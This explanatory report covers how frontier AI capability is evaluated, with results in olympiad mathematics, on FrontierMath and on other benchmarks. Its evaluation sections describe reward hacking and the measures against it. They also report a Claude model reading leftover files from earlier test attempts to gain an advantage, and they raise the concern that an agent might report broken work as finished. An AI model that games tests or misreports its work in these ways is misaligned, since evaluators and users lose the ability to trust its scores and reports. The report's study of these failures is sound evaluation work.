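# How fast frontier AI is improving: evidence from coding, science and autonomous tasks

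## What a capability test is and how its results are read

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Today's frontier models are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to respond to text with text. Developers release new ones every few months. Researchers measure how much each improves on the last by giving it problems in mathematics, science or programming, or longer tasks on a computer, and scoring the work. Much of our knowledge about the pace of AI progress comes from these capability tests.

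Two organisations, METR and Epoch AI, produce a large share of the evidence. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, partly through access that AI companies give it. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI and publishes test results from many sources. The figures on its page *METR Time Horizons*, for example, come directly from METR.

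### A model alone and a model with tools

The simplest test gives a model a question and compares the reply with an answer key. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many actions towards a goal. For example, it might open a file, run a program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory.

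A test of an agent therefore measures both the model and its scaffold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a restrictive scaffold can hold back a capable model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in one plain scaffold with no model-specific code, because commercial scaffolds change between releases and nobody can reproduce a score after an update. *PLE* (2026), a set of 85 engineering tasks, instead pairs models with several scaffolds, and runs Claude Opus 5.5 in seven of them. A shared scaffold makes models easier to compare, but it may understate the ability of a model whose developer has built a better one for it.

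### One run, from task to score

*Harness-Bench* (2026) uses a small office task as its worked example, in which an agent cleans a set of sales data and reports on it. The evaluators put the files in an isolated workspace, give the agent an instruction and leave it to work. Tests normally limit time or computation. In *PLE*, the agent has six hours and can access nothing outside its workspace except the model itself. It sees no marking scheme and gets no score while it works.

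When the agent stops, the evaluators have a transcript and an outcome. The transcript records every tool call, every result and any reasoning the model wrote down. The outcome is the state the agent left its workspace in, which may not match what the agent reported in the transcript. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight booking. The transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

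A grader, here a program, turns the outcome into a number. The sales task has several modules, whose weights add up to 1. A module earns its weight only if all its checks pass. In the example, three modules pass but the report module, worth 0.21, fails because the report is incomplete, so the run scores 0.79. A safety gate then multiplies the total by 1 or 0, so an agent that cleaned the data perfectly but disclosed sensitive records would score 0.

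The *PLE* team grades the files outside the agent's container so that the agent cannot tamper with the grader or look up the reference solutions. This guards against reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Such precautions do not prevent every case, so people still have to check the runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff run each task six times, use language models and keywords to search the runs for suspected reward hacks, and have several reviewers check the flagged ones and settle any changes to the scores. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

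A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Its headline figure is usually the average score over all the tasks, which hides why a system failed the ones it did. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this point. AISI researchers reviewed 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and found refusals and faulty tool use as well as characteristic failures of the models. A refusal scores zero, as a failed attempt does, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to do the task.

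### What a grader can check

A verifiable task is one whose success a program can check quickly. In software, for example, the program can run tests on the code and see whether they pass. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the grader runs the model's submitted code and compares the result with a reference answer. Other tasks need judgement to grade. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, a second language model marks each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. Human experts can also mark answers, but they are slow and expensive.

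Automatic graders are consistent, but they can be wrong. Anthropic describes one that rejected the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and a flight-booking test that a Claude model failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Graders can also be too lenient, since a weak set of tests will pass bad code. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, can raise a score even when the grader works perfectly.

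Automatic checking is used in training as well as in testing. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a model attempts a problem many times and a program scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of steps found in successful attempts more likely. The developer needs only a way to recognise a correct solution, not a worked one, and this is easy for a sum with a known answer or a program with a test suite. The program that scores attempts in training can also be the grader in a test, as it is in *SIA* (2026), a system for improving agents automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, credits this training method with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is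 ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

The tasks that are easiest to test automatically are also the easiest to train on, so a collection of automatically graded benchmarks will probably lean towards the areas where models are improving fastest. Its average is a poor guide to how fast they are improving at everything else.

### One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

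Models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Evaluators report this in three ways. Pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

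Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. In three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. In ten attempts, its chance of succeeding all ten times falls to roughly 6%, while its chance of succeeding at least once rises to almost exactly 100%.

The formulas apply to one task at a time, so applying them to a benchmark average can mislead. An agent that scores 50% might solve half the tasks every time and the other half never, in which case extra attempts change nothing. Or it might have a 50% chance of solving each task, in which case three attempts raise "at least once" to 87.5% and lower "every time" to 12.5%. Evaluators can distinguish these two agents only by running each task repeatedly. The runs must also be independent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage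 on some internal tests by reading files left over from earlier attempts.

The success rate over several attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. In a benchmark, the grader does this. A programmer with a good test suite can do the same, so one success in ten may be enough. Without such a check, someone who generates ten market reports, only one of them good, still has to work out which one it is.

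### How much computation the test allows

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, including long reasoning and repeated attempts. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes between using it on one long attempt, in which the agent can explore and correct its mistakes, and using it on several shorter attempts in parallel. Either can raise the score. If the score is still rising when the model reaches its token limit, the published score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

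McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this on seven benchmarks with budgets far larger than usual. In their main experiment, each model could submit an answer up to 999 times per run. Under one condition, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. Under the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct submission. The second condition makes the task easier because the model doesn't have to judge when it has finished. Benchmark scores are hard to compare when they are reported without the budget and feedback rules, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against compute instead of a single number.

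### Noise, ceilings and growth rates

Even a carefully run test gives an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the true value needs to be defined. It may be the agent's average on these particular tasks or its average on the wider population of tasks from which they came. More attempts at the same tasks can make the estimate of the first average as precise as anyone likes, but uncertainty about the second would remain because the benchmark might have contained other tasks.

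For M tasks with N attempts at each, the variance of the average as an estimate for the wider population is

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M,

where ρ is the agent's chance of success on a task, E means the average over tasks, and τ² measures how much ρ varies between tasks. Take an example from Milletarì and Kundu, in which the agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so that its true average is 35%. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the formula gives an interval of about 9 percentage points either side. Ten attempts at each task narrow it to about 6 points, and no number of further attempts gets it below 5. Only more tasks will do that. Another way to make such an interval is to resample. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks, draws repeatedly from its 507 tasks, keeps all 20 attempts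 at each task drawn, and records how far the average moves. Neither method helps if the tasks were a poor sample to begin with.

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all its tasks have been solved, so it no longer distinguishes between strong systems. This can happen below 100% because some tasks are broken and no agent can pass them. Near the ceiling, only the hardest tasks remain, and a large improvement in a model may raise its score by only a point or two. A rise from 85% to 95% is therefore not the same amount of progress as a rise from 40% to 50%, and scores flattening near the top are weak evidence that models have slowed down.

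Percentages are therefore a poor unit for speed. Researchers who want a growth rate prefer a quantity with no ceiling, such as METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks the model can complete. If such a quantity grows exponentially, the time it takes to double is constant. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so doubling every 7 months means about 3.3-fold growth a year, and doubling every 3.6 months means about 10-fold. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a revision of a few months can change a forecast substantially. Even rounding has an effect. METR (2026) gives one of its trends as 196 days and describes it as 7 months, but a doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, which over three years compounds to 48-fold, compared with 35-fold for 7 months.

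### Three claims that people run together

Suppose a model fixes 80 of the 100 software bugs in a benchmark, using a particular scaffold, a stated token budget and one attempt at each bug. The 80% score describes what happened in that test, and anyone with the same set-up can check it by running the test again.

"The model is good at programming" is a claim about a general ability, but the 100 bugs are only a sample of what programmers do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies a rule from educational and psychological testing theory, which is that the more abstract the conclusion drawn from a score, the more evidence it needs. Here, that evidence would be good results on other programming tests that are built differently. Repeating the same test would not be enough because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss most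 of the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% came with a justification for treating them as valid measures of something important. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes how developers turn a narrow score into a claim about capability, which the wider public then amplifies. People make the opposite mistake when they take a low score under a tight limit on resources as proof that a model lacks the ability.

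"A company can send the model its bug reports and ship the fixes with nobody checking them" is a claim about a job. The job requires autonomy, the ability to carry work through without human help, including choosing the steps, noticing errors and judging when the work is done. A benchmark does much of this for the model, because it comes with the bugs chosen, the instructions written and a check that decides whether a fix is good. METR designs its own tasks to be self-contained, so that a newcomer could do them, whereas an employee draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. The company would also need to know what the model does with the other 20 bugs, especially whether it reports that it failed or hands over a broken fix as finished.

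## Mathematical olympiad results, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for students under 20 who have not started university. Each country sends up to six contestants, who attempt three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. Contestants have to write proofs, and a correct answer without one earns very little.

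Problem 3 of 2025, for example, concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) ≤ cn always holds. Someone who guessed c correctly would still have almost all the work to do, because the answer needs a proof. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) outlines a solution by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. Further substitutions show that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, f(n) must be a power of 2. If an odd prime r divided f(n), setting a = n and b = r would show that f(n), and therefore r, divides r^n − 1. This is impossible because r divides r^n. The rest of the proof shows that f(n) is at most 4n and gives an example that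 reaches 4n, so c is 4.

Markers called coordinators read the proofs. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, they use confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders, and consult each other to keep the marks consistent. A jury then sets the medal cut-offs. *IMO medal boundaries* explains that at most about half the contestants get medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve should get gold. The cut-off depends on how hard the problems were, so "gold-medal level" can mean a different score each year. The IMO's *Results* page gives a gold cut-off of 24 for 2021 and 35 for 2025.

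### 2024: formal proofs and three days of computing

Google DeepMind attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, using a language model to guide a program that makes logical deductions about diagrams. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one below the gold cut-off (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*). That year, 58 of the 609 contestants won gold.

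AlphaProof could try as many lines of argument as time allowed, because the checker would reject the wrong ones. But people first had to translate the problems into the formal language. The systems also exceeded the students' time limit. According to DeepMind, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they solved one problem within minutes and spent up to three days on the others.

One of the four problems was hard. Chen gave it 40 on a difficulty scale for olympiad problems that runs up to 50. Epoch AI found the proof not very insightful, but thought it interesting that AlphaProof had found one at all.

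### 2025: gold in ordinary language

At the start of 2025, language models were still weak at writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. MathArena, a project that tests models on newly released competition problems, gave them the US olympiad of March 2025, which has the same format as the IMO and is about as difficult. Their proofs scored very low, and Epoch AI recalls that no model did well at first. Two months later, Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved one of the medium-hard problems, which Chen had rated 30 for difficulty. On the 2026 US olympiad, a research model with extra inference compute scored 35 out of 42, matching the highest reported total among 340 human competitors.

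In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO. Both solved the first five problems completely and got no points for the sixth. They worked from the same problem statements as the students, wrote their proofs in prose, and kept to the contest's time limits. Models that were already public scored below 40% on the same problems, according to *MathArena* (2025).

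Five of the 630 students scored full marks. Another 21 scored between 36 and 41, and 46 tied with the two AI systems on 35, the gold cut-off. Because of this tie, the jury awarded 72 gold medals, well above one for every twelve students.

OpenAI disclosed little about how much compute it used. Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that OpenAI's model explored many lines of reasoning at once, and that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the computing needs high but gave no cost. Each company submitted only one solution per problem, but a system can write many drafts and pick one. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to letting several students work separately, then meet and hand in the best solution, which would probably raise students' scores too.

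### The dispute over who graded the proofs

DeepMind had arranged for the IMO to grade its proofs. In a statement published by Dawn, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points and said graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI had not formally entered. Three former IMO medallists marked its proofs, and the company announced its result before DeepMind did. The Sizzle reported that an argument followed about whether OpenAI had ignored the organisers' request to delay announcements so that the students would get the attention. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited because of that request.

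Some people close to the contest also doubted that the grading was official. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to assess answer scripts on the spot. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post from the week after the contest, describes claims of official grading as "misrepresentations at best" and calls for future tests under published conditions set by an arbiter outside the AI companies. There were no formal rules for AI entries that year, and the IMO could not vouch for how the companies had produced their proofs.

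These complaints give little reason to doubt the scores. Both companies published their proofs, and one commenter on the coordinator's post read three from each and thought all six would get full marks. The complaints matter more for interpreting the scores, because a company can keep a poor result private, while a student's mark is published even if it is zero. Outsiders therefore saw the successes of 2025 without knowing how many systems had tried and failed.

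### How much of an advance the 2025 gold was

The 2025 problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. Chen rated the first five at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO has had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were rated 50. Epoch AI concluded that the medals were little evidence of new abilities, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had solved before and the sixth was far harder. None of the models found even the correct numerical answer to problem 6.

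No one could tell whether the language models had caught up with AlphaProof, because the contest had no problem close in difficulty to the hardest one AlphaProof solved in 2024. But Epoch AI saw an improvement in reliability, because the models produced five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission for each.

Extra computing could also lift public models to the same level. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, describes a scaffold in which a model writes a proof, looks for errors in it and revises it. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached gold level on the 2025 problems. A commenter on the coordinator's post said that the prompts for two problems in an early version included hints, such as a suggestion to use induction. The published method also works with Grok-4 and GPT-5. Much of the gap between public models'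 poor scores and gold therefore came from how people ran the models.

### 2026: full marks

The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, had a record 666 contestants from 117 countries, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). The gold cut-off was 29. Seven students got a perfect score of 42, as did two Chinese AI systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the social-media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes dots-note-3.0 as a test version and the lightest model in its family.

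The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions. Neither news report gives the compute or the number of attempts used for the two perfect scores.

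NVIDIA's entry scored lower but came with a full account of its method. Moshkov and colleagues used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, with no proof checker, tools or internet access. For each problem, the system wrote 384 attempts, and two of the versions then each graded every attempt eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were full marks. If none passed, it used criticisms of up to 16 of the best attempts to produce 192 revisions, repeating this for up to eight rounds. Each finalist was then graded another 48 times to decide which proof to submit.

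The strict rule made sense because accepting a wrong proof ended the search, while rejecting a correct one only delayed it. On 300 proofs from practice problems, the 16-judgement panel rejected 81% of the correct proofs and accepted about 1% of the wrong ones.

Official IMO graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 points, with full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one point each on 3 and 6. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) puts a student with 31 points in 30th place, and the IMO's table for another team puts 29 points in 40th, so the system would have ranked in the thirties. One British gold medallist had the same marks except for a zero on problem 3. The system used about 4,800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) and generated 2.31 billion tokens. It took about 12 GPU-hours to reach the submitted proof for problem 1 and 479 for problem 2.

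The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes, and the search then made no progress before the deadline. It was left running and found a better solution to problem 6 after nearly eight and a half hours, but its result on problem 3 did not improve. Independent mathematicians gave the new solution to problem 6 four points out of seven.

### Released models and the problem of marking

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, ran models that anyone can use on the same six problems. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* lists each model's best score and its price:

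| Model | Score | Marks on problems 1 to 6 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | $2.39 |
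| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | $0.23 |

The median student scored 16. Most of the models did well on problems 1, 4 and 5 and lost marks on the others. The students' scores followed a similar pattern. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists full marks on problems 1 and 4 for all six members of the UK team. One of them scored 42, and none of the other five got more than one point on problem 3 or problem 6.

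Other tests gave somewhat different scores. Deedy Das, an investor, reported that four systems scored 42 when he gave them the problems. One was Kimi K3, which scored 35 in Cline's test. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes runs of five models in several scaffolds. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both agent scaffolds, while the weaker models failed problem 3 in all 18 runs. Changing the scaffold raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 to 32.0, which moved it from below the silver cut-off of 23 to above the gold cut-off.

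Some of the uncertainty in these unofficial scores comes from marking. The AutoFyn team gave seven points for a complete argument and zero if any essential step lacked a proof. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) prompts a model to award 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. A proof with one small gap in an essential step could get six points on that scale and none on AutoFyn's.

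Model graders can also miss errors. NVIDIA's internal judges gave its entry about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also gave too much credit to the proofs of problems 3 and 6. In practice runs, NVIDIA's judges unanimously passed a proof that relied on a false symmetry claim and reached a conclusion with an explicit counterexample. Unofficial scores of 41 or 42 may therefore be slightly too high if models did the marking. Even if those scores are a few points too high, the strongest released models would still be well above the gold cut-off.

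### The olympiad as a measuring instrument

The IMO avoids several weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. Its problems are new each July, so a model trained before then cannot have memorised the solutions, although it may have seen similar problems. Hundreds of strong students take the same paper, so the human comparison is much better than on most benchmarks. Experts read the proofs, so a model can't score well by guessing the answers.

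The olympiad also tests proofs written in prose, which automatically graded benchmarks leave out because programs can't readily check them. Mathematicians still largely agree on what makes such a proof valid. Epoch AI finds the 2025 results interesting for this reason, since many other kinds of work are hard to check automatically but have standards that experts recognise.

The contest has only six problems, so it is a coarse measure of progress. The best AI scores were 28 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, a gain of one problem a year, but they are not directly comparable. The 2024 score came from specialised systems that had days to work and human help with translation, while the later scores came from language models working within a time limit. The mix of problem difficulties also changed. A score of 35 was only just enough for gold in 2025, when 26 students did better, but the same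 score ranked 17th in 2026.

Olympiad problems also leave out much of what mathematicians do. Each has a precise statement and a solution that a talented teenager can find in an average of an hour and a half, using no university mathematics. Contestants know that a solution exists, so they have reason to keep trying. A researcher has to choose the question, may work for months on a statement that turns out to be false, and often has to invent the definitions that make the problem tractable. A perfect IMO score is good evidence of skill at finding and writing short proofs, but much weaker evidence of skill at these other parts of research.

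AI systems have now reached the maximum score of 42, so the contest can no longer measure further gains in ability, but it can still show how the cost of a given level of performance has fallen. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems needed up to three days and fell a point short of gold. Two years later, in Cline's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the gold cut-off for 12 cents. To measure ability above that level, researchers now use harder problem sets such as FrontierMath, and questions that no mathematician has answered.

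## Research mathematics and science

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI wrote it with more than 60 mathematicians because older benchmarks no longer distinguished the best models from one another. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) describes the three tiers that came out in November 2024. Tier 1 is about as hard as an olympiad or a difficult undergraduate course, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 is closer to the exploratory research of a new doctoral student. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems at first, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years.

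In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project, then condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days.

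The model works alone and can run Python code. It submits a short program that outputs its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. The model can use up to a million tokens, and once it has used 660,000 it must answer in its next message.

The grader does not check the reasoning, so a model can earn the point without a proof. When Tier 4 came out, models had together solved three of its problems, all by relying on correct but unjustified assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved another after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint.

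### From 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score was about 5%. In its comparison of several models, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the benchmark's 48 private problems (13%). GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 (31%), according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%.

Epoch AI then found faults in 42% of the benchmark's problems. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. The June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems across all four tiers and removed another 12. Tier 4 accounted for 12 of the corrections and 7 of the removals, which left it with 43 problems.

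On the revised Tier 4, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 out of 41 problems, excluding two of the tier's 43 problems that are public. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

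Models have improved, but the increases in their scores are not all comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, because models had begun to run out of tokens. The June revision probably raised scores too. Under the old version, a model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong reference answer got no credit, so part of the jump from 38% to 75% may come from corrections to the benchmark rather than better models. The cleanest comparison is within the revised set, where the best score rose from about 31 of the 41 problems to 40 in a few months.

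### The dispute over OpenAI's access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying.

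The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the group should have pushed harder to be open about its partnership with OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that drew attention to the funding, saw an obvious conflict of interest and wanted a written commitment.

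When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this, they should have done worse on the remaining problems, whose solutions Epoch AI had held back. GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on the held-back problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (42% against 52%) but much higher on those in Tier 4 (55% against 25%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and a moderate advantage could go undetected in samples this small. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which reached 88% even though only OpenAI had access to the solutions, so that access cannot explain most of the rise.

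### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam covers mathematics and many other academic subjects. To build it, Phan and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from experts, keeping only those that the leading models of the time got wrong. The best model scored 8%, partly because of this selection. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude had tools and the early models did not, so the increase reflects tool use as well as better models.

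Some of the exam's reference answers are wrong. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's chemistry and biology questions. After a later review, the organisers estimated that the figure was closer to 18%. With this many errors, nobody knows what score a perfect expert would get, and a model's correct answers might be marked wrong.

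The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. Readers can infer little about the pace of progress from that score until several generations of models have been tested on the new version.

### Unsolved problems as a benchmark

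Since January 2026, Epoch AI has also used *FrontierMath: Open Problems* to test models on problems that no one had solved. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Such a grid is very hard to find, but a program can easily check one by comparing every pair of rows. Epoch AI writes a checking program for each problem and gives each model four runs. It adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

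In August 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution to the Hadamard problem and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. A day earlier, it had marked another problem as solved by humans, although one of the solvers thought that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human reasoning and the AI's. In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and applied it to several earlier cases. The number of problems "solved by AI" therefore depends on how Epoch AI defines its labels.

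The list of problems has also changed. The first one AI solved was a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and then tried several times to settle. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports Brian's view that a solution would merit publication in a specialist journal. Epoch AI later decided the problem was not notable enough and dropped it. It dropped others because its checking programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the kind its programs can check, so the highest possible score is unknown.

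### The Riemann hypothesis

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. A program can check such proofs only if they are written in a formal language such as Lean, which AlphaProof used at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that is closely tied to the primes. The points where it equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Apart from some well-understood ones, all the zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that the zeros in this strip all lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. If they do, the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly √x.

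Before October 2026, mathematicians had ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function only in thin regions at the edges of the critical strip, which narrow with height. That month, an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that this limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full Riemann hypothesis. The 199-page proof came with a version in Lean.

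Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had worked on with Claude. As a specialist, he chose much of the work's direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier setting and then guided the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

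Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed it the next day. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code to confirm that every step was valid. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts have to read the formal statement themselves because a checker cannot verify that it correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

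Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### An algorithm and an attack on lattices

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper giving a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree. In a network where every link has a numerical weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects everything with the lowest total weight. Computer scientists had known since 1995 how to find one in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network, but only with an algorithm that makes random choices. Whether a deterministic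 algorithm could do the same had been open for decades.

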